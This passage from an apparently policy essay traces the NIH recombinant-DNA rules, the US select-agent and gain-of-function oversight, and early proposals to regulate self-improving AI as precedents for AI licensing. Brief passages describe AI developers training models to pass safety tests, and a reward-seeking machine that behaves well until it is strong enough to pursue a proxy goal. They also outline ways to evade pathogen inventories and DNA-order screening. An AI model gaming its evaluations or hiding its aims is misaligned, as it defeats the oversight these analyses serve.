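Some cities and states acted on their own. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to P3 and P4 research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and appointed a review board. Its members included a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business, a nurse, a social worker, an engineer and a doctor, none of whom knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After hearing more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended that the research go ahead,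 largely under the NIH Guidelines with a few extra restrictions. The council adopted its report in February 1977. Princeton, Berkeley and several other towns also made the Guidelines compulsory, as did New York State and Maryland.

Elsewhere companies could take part voluntarily. In January 1980 the NIH added a section to the Guidelines that let them register experiments and submit plans for review, with protection for trade secrets. By 1983, 51 companies had registered their biosafety committees. Several, including makers of human insulin and interferon, also asked to grow more than 10 litres of bacteria and waited for the NIH's approval, although no national law required it. This is more cooperation than one would expect from a voluntary scheme, but nobody knows how many companies stayed out, and by then the NIH was relaxing the rules every few months.

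### The insulin experiment in San Francisco

The first serious breach came within a year of the Guidelines. In early 1977 several groups were racing to clone a mammalian gene, which means isolating it and copying it in bacteria. Axel Ullrich, at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), was working on the rat gene for insulin. He used pBR322, a new plasmid created at UCSF. The NIH's advisory committee had provisionally approved the plasmid in January, but the Guidelines also required the NIH director to certify it, and he had not done so.

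Ullrich, who had been in the country for six months, apparently mistook approval for certification. Laboratories passed on news of such decisions by telephone, and the responsible NIH office described itself as "desperately understaffed". A second researcher at UCSF made the same mistake while cloning the rat growth hormone gene.

Accounts differ on how soon the researchers destroyed the material after realising their error. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported the researchers' claim that they did so immediately. By Cook-Deegan's account, Ullrich learned at a laboratory meeting on 4 February that the NIH had not certified the plasmid, confirmed on 2 March that he had cloned the gene, and destroyed the bacteria on 19 March. He then cloned the gene again with a different plasmid, which the NIH certified in April. The group announced its success in May without mentioning the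 first attempt.

This became public on 30 September, when the reporter Nicholas Wade wrote about it in *Science*. No inspector had discovered it. After Senate hearings and two investigations, the university and the NIH took no further action. In 1995 a federal judge in a patent dispute between the University of California and the drug company Eli Lilly cast doubt on the investigations' findings.

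The experiment never endangered anyone. pBR322 was safer than the plasmid Ullrich was allowed to use, and the NIH certified it in July. For about half a year, the researchers had the best and safest tool in the field but could not legally use it, while their rivals tried to get ahead of them. A waiting period for AI would put developers in a similar position. The company with the best model would be under the most pressure to start early, just as the breach took place at one of the most advanced gene-cloning laboratories.

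Funding rules can hurt a researcher who has broken none of them. An environmental group found that the NIH had no formal agreement on file for the recombinant DNA experiments of Charles Thomas at Harvard, who openly called the dangers "imaginary". The NIH put his grants for this research on hold for five months. Investigators concluded that his laboratory had always complied and that the document was missing because of a bureaucratic mix-up.

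### Martin Cline's patients

Martin Cline, a professor of medicine at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), knowingly broke the rules. He believed he could treat severe inherited blood diseases by putting new genes into patients' blood-forming cells. In May 1979 he asked a UCLA committee for permission to treat patients with sickle cell disease. A year later the committee had still not decided. In July 1980 he treated one patient in Israel and one in Italy for thalassaemia, a related disease.

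According to the Departmental Appeals Board's *UCLA School of Medicine, DAB No. 340* (1982), a federal decision on Cline's appeal, an Israeli committee approved his plan after asking both UCLA and the NIH whether it came under the recombinant DNA rules. The plan Cline described did not, but he used recombinant genes anyway because he thought they were more likely to work and no riskier. He told the Israeli doctors about the change by telephone after he had gone home. UCLA's committee turned down his original proposal because it wanted more experiments on mice first.

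The NIH withheld $162,283 from one of Cline's grants and put conditions on the others. He needed the NIH's advance approval for further work on human subjects or with recombinant DNA, and reviewers of his future applications would receive the report on his case. He also resigned as chair of his department. Cline appealed, arguing that UCLA's committee had been slow and lacked expertise, and that the penalty was too harsh. The Appeals Board rejected the appeal in August 1982, two years after the experiments.

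Cline treated the patients abroad and partly with UCLA's own money, but the rules still applied because the NIH supported his university. Cook-Deegan thinks the damage to Cline's reputation hurt him most, and that this was fitting because he had perhaps acted to improve it. Such a sanction works on people who need grants and their colleagues' respect. Like any penalty after the fact, it came too late to protect the two patients.

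### Why the NIH relaxed the rules

In June 1977 specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to assess the risks of *E. coli* K-12. They agreed that the strain was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. Since most experiments used this strain, the conclusion removed much of the reason for the strictest rules. Further meetings dealt with viruses and plant diseases.

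The NIH published revised Guidelines in December 1978, after a public hearing and 170 written responses. It lowered the containment level for most experiments and exempted the least hazardous classes. It also added a procedure for changing the rules. Anyone could propose an amendment, the NIH published it for comment, and the advisory committee discussed it in an open meeting and voted. The Guidelines then changed about every three months, mostly towards lower containment, more exemptions and fewer advance approvals.

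The evidence was good but incomplete when the NIH started to relax the rules. The Falmouth conclusion was an expert consensus about one strain, and the NIH's own programme of risk-assessment experiments began only in 1979. The absence of accidents proved little at first, because containment might have prevented them, but it became more persuasive as containment was relaxed. By 1983, Talbot reports, thousands of laboratories had produced millions of clones without any demonstrated hazard. The Christian Science Monitor's *Promise and challenge of genetics* reported in 1981 that the Office of Technology Assessment also found the early fears of dangerous new microbes largely ill-founded. The Office did not consider the methods risk-free, though, and work with pathogens still needed strict controls, which the United States later made legally binding.

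### Was Asilomar a success?

Asilomar is well regarded by people who want AI researchers to govern themselves, and some of them named the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles after it. Much of this reputation is deserved. The pause held, research resumed within months, and the rules did not stop UCSF from cloning the first mammalian gene less than a year after they took effect. Cook-Deegan considers it a "remarkable success" that the Guidelines adapted to new knowledge and that scientists, including many with private funding, mostly respected them.

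The recombinant DNA record shows that scientists will put up with early restrictions that are narrow and easy to revise, at least for a while. It can't show that such rules would prevent a disaster, because the danger turned out to be small. Cook-Deegan doubts that scientists' patience would have lasted if the rules had been more burdensome or less flexible. He compares them to racing drivers who were willing to "hold position for a few laps under the caution flag" but would not have accepted a permanent limit on the engine.

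Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, object that the public had little say. This is true of the conference, where nearly everyone was a scientist, a lawyer or a reporter. The NIH later partly corrected this. Its advisory committee began as 14 scientists, added two lay members in 1976 and grew to 25 members in 1978, with at least six places for people who knew about law, ethics, public health or similar subjects. Each local committee also had to include two members from outside the institution. Seven citizens on the Cambridge board, none with a background in the field, ended up close to the NIH's position, which suggests that the scientists had less to fear from the public than some of them thought.

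Another objection is that the conference left out biological warfare. Its summary statement is about accidents, and a government could follow every containment rule and still make a biological weapon. That limit is reasonable for laboratory safety rules, but it matters a great deal for AI, where people worry about deliberate misuse as well as accidents. Emery-Xu and colleagues make a related point about enforcement, that professional disapproval cannot restrain people whose rewards come from outside the profession.

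The participants foresaw commercial use and warned of serious problems if industry applied the technique on a large scale, but they had no means of binding companies. Commercial interest arrived quickly. Shortly after the Guidelines came out, Stanford asked the NIH to review its policy on patents for recombinant DNA inventions, according to correspondence in the NIH's *The Patenting of Recombinant DNA Research Inventions Developed Under DHEW Support* (1977). Asilomar's inability to bind companies seems the most serious of the three objections for anyone who wants to copy the model, because companies now do most frontier AI research.

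### The six questions

The NIH controlled experiments, before there was any product to license, which makes the Guidelines a closer precedent for RSI than the rules for plutonium. Applying them also didn't require counting anything. A researcher knew in advance which organism the DNA came from and which host would receive it, and could look up the rule. An AI research task is harder to classify beforehand, because its purpose may not be clear from the code, and the author may not know how much the code will help until someone tries it.

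The NIH sent the Guidelines to more than 25,000 grantees and had to leave most of the supervision to local committees, whose members knew the laboratories well but were mostly the researchers' colleagues. An AI regulator would have only a handful of companies to watch, so it could send its own inspectors, and the UCSF case is a good reason to do so.

The precedent is weakest on penalties, because frontier AI developers hardly depend on federal grants and would lose little if they were withdrawn. Commercial rivalry also raises the reward for breaking a rule. Being first to clone insulin brought scientific fame and the hope of a valuable patent, and even those rewards were enough to strain the system in its first year. The largest gap in the rules was that they did not cover private industry, which was tolerable mainly because the technique proved safe.

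AI also has no good counterpart to biological containment. A company can isolate the computers on which a model runs, which resembles using a P3 or P4 laboratory. But the NIH could also ask for measurements of how well a weakened bacterium survived outside the laboratory, and refuse the strain if it survived too well. There is no accepted test to show that a capable model would be harmless outside the isolated computers. Containment would also solve only part of the problem, because a company that uses AI to build a better model usually intends to release that model, whereas the biologists could publish what they had learned and leave the bacteria in the laboratory.

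## Dangerous pathogens since 1996: registered laboratories and reviewed experiments

The NIH's rules for recombinant DNA applied only to institutions that took federal money. Congress made rules for dangerous pathogens that bound private laboratories too, but only after two crimes.

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist in Ohio, ordered plague bacteria by post from a commercial supplier, using the letterhead of a laboratory that did not exist. Owning the bacteria was legal, so prosecutors charged him with fraud. A 1996 antiterrorism law required the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to list dangerous pathogens and toxins and regulate their transfer. Laboratories had to register before they sent or received anything on the list. They did not have to report pathogens, such as anthrax, that they already had and did not transfer.

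In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people. The government had no complete record of who held anthrax, since it had regulated only transfers. The Bioterrorism Act of June 2002 extended the rules to possession and use, and that December HHS issued the first regulations under it, *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2002). The security checks took longer. According to the Federal Register (2005), HHS amended the rules in November 2003 to allow provisional certificates for laboratories and staff whose checks were unfinished, and issued the final rule in March 2005. Even after a recent attack, the government took six months from the Act's passage to issue binding rules and almost three years to finalize them.

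### What a registered laboratory has to do

The Federal Select Agent Program runs the system through two agencies. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) oversees agents that threaten people, and the agriculture department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service oversees those that threaten crops and livestock. They share responsibility for agents that threaten both people and animals. HHS decides what to list by weighing an agent's effect on health, how contagious it is and whether treatments or vaccines exist, as CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024) explains.

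A university that wants to study plague must register for that pathogen, and needs further approval if it later wants to work on anthrax. It appoints a "responsible official", an employee who answers for compliance, and writes plans against theft, infection and emergencies. The FBI checks the background of everyone who will have access to the pathogen. Inspectors visit before the university gets its certificate. The whole process can take a year, according to a laboratory official cited in *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023), a study of the programme for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.

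A laboratory must keep records of the bacteria it receives. The 2005 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations required it to record how many vials or other containers it had acquired, the room and freezer where it stored them, who took them out and put them back, and every entry into the area. The Code's *Notification of theft, loss, or release* requires the laboratory to tell the programme and the police immediately if a vial goes missing, even if someone later finds it.

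Inspectors return every three years to decide whether to renew the registration, and at least once in between, often without warning. Anderson-Samways and Acharya cite a survey of about 2,250 violations, which found that unannounced inspections uncovered more of the high-risk ones. Two former officials told them this was because laboratories tidy up when they know the inspection date.

Under the Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions*, a laboratory with several serious violations must either correct them within 30 days or agree a corrective plan with the programme. The programme can also suspend work on one agent, by one researcher or in one room, which is easier than closing the whole laboratory. It can also revoke the laboratory's registration. Possessing a select agent without registration is a federal crime that carries up to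 five years in prison.

A few experiments need separate permission even in a registered laboratory. These include making an agent resistant to a drug that doctors use against it, and combining parts of the viruses that cause SARS and COVID-19. Between 2014 and 2021, CDC received 113 requests for this permission. Only 20 were for experiments that needed it, and CDC refused 8 of those.

In 2024, the year covered by its latest annual report, the Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered laboratories and other institutions, 36% academic and 17% commercial. It carried out 196 inspections. There were 8,902 people with valid clearances, and the programme denied access to 18. Registrants reported no thefts and nine losses, eight of which were record-keeping errors. They also reported 273 releases, a category that includes torn gloves and failed equipment. None led to illness or to spread outside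 a laboratory.

The programme suspended or revoked ten registrations from 2003 to 2016 and none in 2024. The absence of any in 2024 may be because laboratories behaved well or because inspectors were lenient, and the totals don't show which. The public could not follow any of this closely until June 2016, when the programme published its first yearly figures (CDC, *Federal Select Agent Program first annual report released*, 2016).

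### Vials nobody had recorded

On 1 July 2014 a government scientist clearing out a cold-storage room on the NIH campus in Maryland found old vials labelled "variola", the virus that causes smallpox. International agreement allows only two laboratories, one in Atlanta and one in Russia, to keep it. The vials seemed to date from the 1950s. CDC tested them and found live virus in two. They had gone unregistered through more than a decade of select agent rules because laboratories can register only the pathogens they know they have.

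This was an extreme case of a common problem. *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting*, a training website's summary of a Federal Register notice, reports that select agents have turned up in unregistered places at least 100 times since 2003. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program proposed a special form for such finds, according to its *HHS/USDA Notices of Proposed Rulemaking*.

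Staff at the Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah knew which samples they had but were wrong about what was in them. Dugway irradiated anthrax spores to kill them, then sent them to other laboratories to use in developing detectors and tests. In May 2015 the Defense Department disclosed that some of the spores were still alive, and the investigation found that Dugway had been shipping live anthrax for years to dozens of laboratories in the United States and abroad. Nobody fell ill. Anderson-Samways and Acharya report that Dugway had ignored results from its own tests that showed a problem.

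The rules exempt dead agents, so laboratories stopped applying the rules to the live spores once somebody had recorded the spores as dead. CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2016) proposed that each laboratory produce a "kill curve" by exposing an agent to increasing amounts of a treatment until none survives, and that it use only validated methods to kill agents. A rule that exempted AI models after companies removed a dangerous ability would need a similar standard of proof that the ability was gone.

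The list also changes slowly. SARS spread around the world in 2003, but HHS did not add the virus to the list until October 2012 (*Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review*, 2012). Removing an agent can take just as long. In February 2015, CDC asked whether it should drop three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that cause a treatable disease that kills 1 to 2% of untreated patients. It proposed dropping them in 2016, asked again in 2020 and proposed it again in 2024, noting that 286 commenters wanted one of the species removed so that vaccine research for livestock could go ahead. The Federal Register (2024) published the final rule in December 2024, and the change took effect the next month. The law requires a review every two years, so the delay came from what happened after each review.

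### Why counting does not work

Unlike a theft of plutonium, a theft of bacteria may leave no gap in the accounts, because bacteria multiply. If they divide once an hour, a single cell has more than a million descendants after 20 hours. A technician could touch a wire to a culture, carry away an invisible smear and grow as much as he liked at home. The number and weight of the vials in the freezer would still match the inventory.

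CDC recognized this weakness in 2016, when it asked the public what rule could let a laboratory notice a theft or loss without relying on "an accurate, current inventory". Its 2024 proposals still relied on inventories. Inventories help a laboratory notice a missing vial and make somebody responsible for each freezer, but a thief who knows how to culture bacteria can take a small sample and leave the vial behind.

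The same list includes toxins, which cannot reproduce and so can be regulated by quantity. The Code of Federal Regulations required laboratories to record how much toxin they destroyed, and the rules exempt small amounts, as nuclear rules do. A small amount of a living agent matters as much as a large one, because it can reproduce.

The programme therefore depends heavily on controlling people, through background checks and entry logs, but these have limits too. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines, had sent the 2001 anthrax letters. He died before any trial, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker's job gave him a legitimate reason to have anthrax, and a background check might not have stopped him.

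### Judging an experiment by its likely result

The list restricts who may hold a pathogen, but it does much less to restrict how they modify it. In 2011, such modifications became the main worry.

Two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. In December 2011 a federal advisory board recommended that the journals publishing the work leave out the details of the methods. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this work, which lasted a year. The board changed its mind in March after seeing revised papers, and both were published in full by June.

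The NIH had funded both projects. The argument began after the experiments were over and the viruses existed, so only publication was left to control. In March 2012 the government told its agencies to look for such risks earlier, by reviewing research that used any of 15 listed agents and could have any of seven worrying results. A 2014 policy gave universities a role in the review.

In October 2014, after the smallpox discovery and an anthrax accident at CDC, the White House paused new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Such experiments are called "gain-of-function" research because the virus gains an ability. The pause lasted until December 2017, when HHS adopted a process for reviewing such proposals before the NIH funded them. Unlike the biologists' pause of 1974, this one did not end in broad agreement,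 and the dispute over gain-of-function research continued.

A policy issued in May 2024 merged oversight of research open to misuse with oversight of research on enhanced pandemic pathogens. It was due to start on 6 May 2025, and institutions had prepared for it. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order requiring the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days, as the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* records. The order also suspended federal funding for research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function work. In September Reason (2025) reported that the deadline had passed without a new policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for the NIH, told the magazine there was no practical reason for the delay.

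### The policy of July 2026

The replacement came out on 28 July 2026, almost 15 months after the order. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces the list of agents with a list of seven results, including making an agent more harmful or more transmissible, helping it escape vaccines or drugs, changing which species it infects, and recreating an extinct agent. Research counts as dangerous gain-of-function research if it aims at or has a substantial risk of producing one of these results, and could also do serious harm to society. Federal agencies may not fund such research.

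Research that merely could produce such a result is "potential" gain-of-function research, and the government may still fund it after a review. The researcher first decides whether the project might qualify and attests to the answer in writing. If it might, a university committee helps weigh the risks and benefits and draw up a plan that changes the experiment to avoid the forbidden results. The funding agency passes the plan to a single national review body, which should give its recommendation within 90 days. If the work later becomes dangerous, the researcher must stop at once and tell the agency within 24 hours.

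An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. These penalties are much heavier than those of the 1970s. The system is weakest at the first step, where a researcher can avoid the review by answering "no". The national body may audit up to a quarter of the "no" responses each year, which should deter careless answers.

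It is also hard to say where "substantial risk" begins. The policy counts a potential result if relevant experts would see a "non-trivial likelihood" of it, and excludes results they would think possible but highly unlikely. In 2010 a National Research Council committee, whose report Anderson-Samways and Acharya discuss, concluded that it would be decades before anyone could predict how dangerous an organism is from its genetic sequence with the certainty a regulator needs. The committee also worried that a method good enough to predict a dangerous organism would help someone design one.

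*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), written for a federation of biological societies, treats the move from a pathogen list to a risk-based approach as the main change. The policy applies only to institutions with federal life sciences funding, which must also report risky work they do with other money. Companies that take no such funding are only "strongly encouraged" to do the same. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research would require further legislation. The policy also does not cover most purely computational work, including the design of new agents. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy does not ban the use of AI in hazardous biology but has the science office convene a group to monitor developments.

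The review system was still new at the end of 2026. The policy gave agencies 90 days to create the national body, 120 days to issue guidance and 180 days, until January 2027, to change their contracts and grants. The suspension of May 2025 stays in force until the guidance and the review system are in place. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists a June 2025 notice on ending or suspending projects under the order. The temporary ban on some researchers' work has therefore lasted longer than the time planned for writing the policy.

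### Checking orders for DNA

Someone who cannot obtain a virus may be able to build it from DNA, which companies make to order. Before filling an order, a company can compare the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and check who the customer is. If part of the order matches smallpox and the customer has no laboratory, the company can refuse. Screening relies on a few suppliers instead of many users, and it does not depend on laboratories' records of the pathogens in their freezers.

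HHS has published voluntary guidance on screening DNA orders since 2010. In 2024 the White House issued a framework under which researchers with federal funding would have to buy from companies that screen. The executive order of May 2025 told the science office to revise or replace this framework too, within 90 days. No federal law at the time required DNA makers in general to screen their orders, and the July 2026 policy did not add such a requirement. The select agent rules already cover genetic material that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus, and treat it like the virus itself.

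A customer can try to evade screening by splitting an order between several companies, much as GAO's investigators collected small radioactive sources from different sellers. Screening also shares the list's main defect, because it works best against sequences already identified as dangerous, and a new design may not resemble any of them.

### The proposal to use the programme as a model for AI

Anderson-Samways and Acharya think the select agent programme is a good precedent for licensing the development of the highest-risk AI models while leaving other developers alone. They were interested mainly because its rules apply during research. Most licences cover a finished product, but a pathogen can infect someone or be stolen while scientists are still studying it, and AI models can also do harm or be stolen before release.

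They would also keep government inspectors and add outside advisers, continuous training and unannounced visits. They would keep safety tests secret from AI companies or change them often, since a company could otherwise train its model to pass them. They accept that an AI regulator would find it harder to hire experts than the select agent program does, because AI companies pay so much more than the government. Many select agent inspectors have doctorates in microbiology or related fields, and most laboratory staff whom GAO interviewed considered them competent.

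The paper's evidence that the programme works is weaker than its overall verdict suggests. Officials suspended or revoked ten registrations among some 300 laboratories, which shows that they enforced the rules but not how many accidents they prevented. All three people interviewed for the paper were former CDC officials who had worked with the programme. One of them still thought registration necessary even though she was by then subject to inspections herself, so her opinion carries more weight.

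The paper criticises the programme for covering known pathogens but missing engineered ones, which it considers the greater danger. It favours the Canadian system, under which any laboratory working with human pathogens needs a licence and must submit a plan for controlling the risks of its research, including the risk of creating something worse. Canada also keeps a list of agents for extra security, but these account for only 0.2% of the regulated work. Since the paper appeared, the United States has moved towards judging research by risk, but only as a condition of funding. American law now has a list that binds private companies, but its review of research's likely results mostly does not bind them. AI regulation would need to bind private companies, as the list does, and judge research flexibly by its likely results, as the review does.

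Reviewing risks is difficult when nobody can predict them, and the paper concedes that this may be true of AI. It suggests slowing or pausing AI development until prediction improves. That goes well beyond the select agent programme, which has never stopped a whole field. The paper also notes that Congress acted only after terrorist attacks, so comparably strict AI rules might not come until after an AI disaster.

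It is uncertain how much the programme has hindered research. In a survey from 2004 and 2005, about 40% of select agent researchers reported using research money for security upgrades, and over 20% reported trouble collaborating. A literature review that the paper cites found contradictory evidence on lost innovation. In an executive order on the programme, reproduced by CustomsMobile, the government warned that the cost and complexity of compliance "could discourage research". The order created a top tier for the agents most open to misuse, so that the strictest security would apply only to them.

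### The six questions

The pathogen rules control materials, people and certain experiments, and each control covers some of what the others miss. A small inspectorate can visit roughly all the holders each year. The programme can suspend one project or one team. For an AI regulator, that power would be more credible than a threat to close a whole company.

Pathogens resemble AI most closely in being hard to count. Model weights can be copied, much as bacteria multiply, and old copies can sit forgotten on a company's servers as the smallpox vials did in the cold room. An AI regulator could borrow the access logs and background checks used for pathogens, but should expect the same trouble with insiders. A stolen frontier model is harder to use than stolen bacteria, because it needs expensive computers to run, while bacteria need little more than broth and warmth.

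The penalties in the pathogen rules are also a better model for AI than those of the recombinant DNA era, because registration is compulsory and unregistered possession is a crime. Similar penalties would apply even to an AI company that had never sought a federal grant.

The list of agents is much harder to copy. Anthrax is dangerous in anyone's hands, so officials can name it and restrict access to it. No step in AI research is dangerous in that way, so a list of forbidden steps would have to include ordinary work such as speeding up training code. Reviewing experiments by what they are likely to produce is a better fit, and AI companies already do something similar when they set capability thresholds for their own models. But a virologist who passes a flu virus from ferret to ferret usually knows which ability the virus might gain, whereas in AI research the gain may come from many small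 tasks, none of which matters much alone.

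## Early proposals to regulate self-improving AI, 1965 to 2024

People began writing about self-improving AI decades before anyone had built it, whereas biologists already knew how to splice DNA when they agreed to restrict the work. The writers on AI therefore had to guess how fast it would improve, and their guesses largely determined what they thought a government could achieve.

### From Good's machine to seed AI

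I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, set out the basic argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (as reproduced by the e-book service Bookmate).

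I. J. Good's 1965 essay, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so he did not want anyone to slow down. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, according to *I. J. Good*, a page in Boys Who Cried AI, a collection of failed predictions. That left up to 35 years to prepare, but very little time after the machine was built, because control would then depend on its docility. The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that machines would improve quickly. A machine that can design a better successor might still need years to do it, and the gain might be small.

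Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), thought the process could start with a "seed AI", a program able to understand and rewrite its own code, even if it began well below human ability. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of the field, summarises his reasoning. Natural selection made people intelligent, but people have never been able to change the basic mental processes that produce their intelligence. A mind that could edit itself could also improve its ability to make further improvements. This works only if there are large improvements to find, in which case a government might see nothing alarming until it was too late to act.

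### The argument of 2003

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist in Madison, Wisconsin, thought the SIAI guidelines left out politics. In May 2003 he posted *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* to two mailing lists. He expected companies and governments, not individual researchers, to build the most powerful AI systems and to give them their builders' goals, such as profit or military power. He argued that only a public movement could force these institutions to protect everyone else, and that it would need a government agency to monitor AI development and enforce the rules.

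Yudkowsky (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, replied the next day that the danger was accident, not selfishness. He knew of no guidelines that would make a project safe unless its researchers understood the problem well enough to have written the guidelines themselves. He also thought Hibbard wrongly assumed that everyone's AI would improve at roughly the same rate and that officials could tell from a design whether it was safe. But he said he might write the matter off as "ordinary politics" if AI systems were merely powerful programs incapable of rapid self-improvement.

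The two men disagreed mostly about how fast AI would improve, as the AI researcher Ben Goertzel pointed out in the same discussion. Hibbard expected years or decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and very rapid improvement. He conceded that regulation would come too late if the change left the public no time to react. He also thought that regulating the research of 2003 would do more harm than good, since nobody was close to real machine intelligence, and that regulation should wait until machines began to surprise people.

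Yudkowsky then asked for one specific rule, detailed enough to enforce, that would make a good outcome more likely. He said every supporter of AI regulation had failed this challenge. Hibbard proposed a rule for any machine that could learn and could perform more than a set number of operations per second, which he guessed should be about 10^15. Such a machine would have to start with human happiness as its only goal. Another program, trained by experts, would judge happiness from people's faces, voices and body language. Harmless uses that inspectors had checked would be exempt.

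His plan for enforcement was more detailed than the rule. In the strict version, only a government project could build such machines. Chips faster than roughly a trillion operations per second would either stop working if too many were linked without an inspection certificate, or be allowed only in inspected data centres. The police would recruit informers, because an ambitious project needs many people, some of whom would quarrel. In the milder version, private projects could get a licence if they accepted inspectors inside their design teams and convinced those inspectors that the design complied. Treaties would create international bodies like the IAEA.

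Hibbard's numbers proved too low. He thought a trillion operations per second would be plenty for a chip in someone's home, and that chips would stop getting faster at about that speed. A PlayStation 5, released in 2020, performs about ten trillion. He also foresaw the opposite problem, that somebody might achieve human-level intelligence with far less computing power than the limit. Any rule of this kind needs someone with the authority to change the number.

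Yudkowsky objected to the goal itself. He argued that a machine rewarded for signs of happiness could satisfy the rule by filling the world with tiny smiling mannequins, and that it would seem to behave well until it was strong enough to do so. Hibbard answered that an intelligent machine would learn what makes people happy in the long run, such as family, freedom and meaningful work. Yudkowsky had the stronger argument, because knowing what people want does not give a machine a reason to pursue it when its reward depends on something else. But his objection does not apply to the licences, the chip controls or the inspectors, because none of them depends on that goal.

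In *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hibbard (2006) asked how anyone would enforce a safe design without a government, unless SIAI meant to build the first AI and take over the world before governments could react. The question was fair, because a safe design protects people only if other developers also use it or something stops those who don't.

### Why nuclear treaties were a poor guide

The international bodies Hibbard proposed would have had to work between rival states. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) discussed the common objection that regulation would fail, as some thought nuclear controls had, because countries would compete. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) argued that countries would gain more from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find it harder.

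They would gain more because losing the race would be worse. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and the later ones could still deter the earlier ones. If AI greatly accelerated research, a country a few months behind could end up many generations of technology behind, and the leader might be able to disarm it safely. Development would also be dangerous in itself, because a country that built an unsafe AI would put everyone at risk but would get most of the benefit of being first.

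Verification would be harder than under a nuclear treaty because AI research needed only skilled people and computers, not rare materials and large specialised plants. Inspectors would have to watch scientists and computers throughout each country. Punishment might also come too late. Other countries can impose sanctions after a country breaks a nuclear treaty, but a secret intelligence explosion could make the violator strong enough to ignore them.

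Shulman and Armstrong saw one possible solution in using early AI systems to help with enforcement. In related work described by Sotala and Yampolskiy, Shulman suggested machine inspectors that would have unlimited access to a country's secrets but could report only treaty violations. Governments might accept such an inspector more readily than a foreign official, but they would first have to trust the machine, and whether anyone can trust advanced AI is part of the problem the treaty is meant to address.

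*Racing to the Precipice*, a later paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models a race in which each team can skimp on safety to finish first. More teams and more hostility between them can increase the danger. So can more information about rivals' progress, because a team that knows a rival is close has a stronger reason to cut corners. If real companies behave this way, it would be safer for them to report their progress to a regulator in confidence than to publish it. However, the model assumes that the first AI will be extremely powerful. If it were less powerful, teams would have less reason to take the risk.

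### How much time there would be

Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, set out the best-known version of the disagreement about speed in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He distinguished three speeds of "takeoff", the move from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A slow takeoff would last decades or centuries, long enough for governments to try policies, see the results and set up new institutions. A moderate takeoff would take months or years, so people could respond but would have little time to test different approaches or negotiate. A fast takeoff would take minutes, hours or days, and people could rely only on what they had prepared beforehand. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff unlikely because he expected the effort going into AI to grow quickly and thought further improvement might not get much harder.

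Governments may need most of the duration of what Bostrom called a moderate takeoff just to finish a set of rules. The American rules on possessing pathogens were finished more than three years after the anthrax letters, and the IAEA's Additional Protocol six years after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme. Sotala and Yampolskiy count any takeoff of a few years or less as "hard" for much the same reason, although earlier writers had used the word only for takeoffs of months or less.

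They also warn that a takeoff can look slow and then speed up. Suppose an improvement takes people 100 days, and AI can do its share of the work almost instantly. The improvement takes 50 days when AI does half the work and one day when it does 99%. Most of the acceleration comes at the end, as the last human tasks disappear, so a government that watched only the overall speed would get little warning. In practice AI's share also takes time, because experiments have to run on computers, and this would make the speedup less abrupt. There is still good reason to measure how much of the work people do, as well as how fast the models improve.

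The survey also covers early proposals for regulating research into artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide variety of tasks. Several resemble the rules for biology. Yampolskiy and a co-author had proposed review boards like those that universities use for medical research, with powers ranging from supervision to a complete ban. Richard Posner, an American judge, wanted a federal board to review dangerous projects and forbid any that put human survival at undue risk. The most detailed plan, by a writer named Wilson, was a treaty that would require member countries to regulate or temporarily prohibit a type of research once a body of experts found a "reasonable level of concern" about it.

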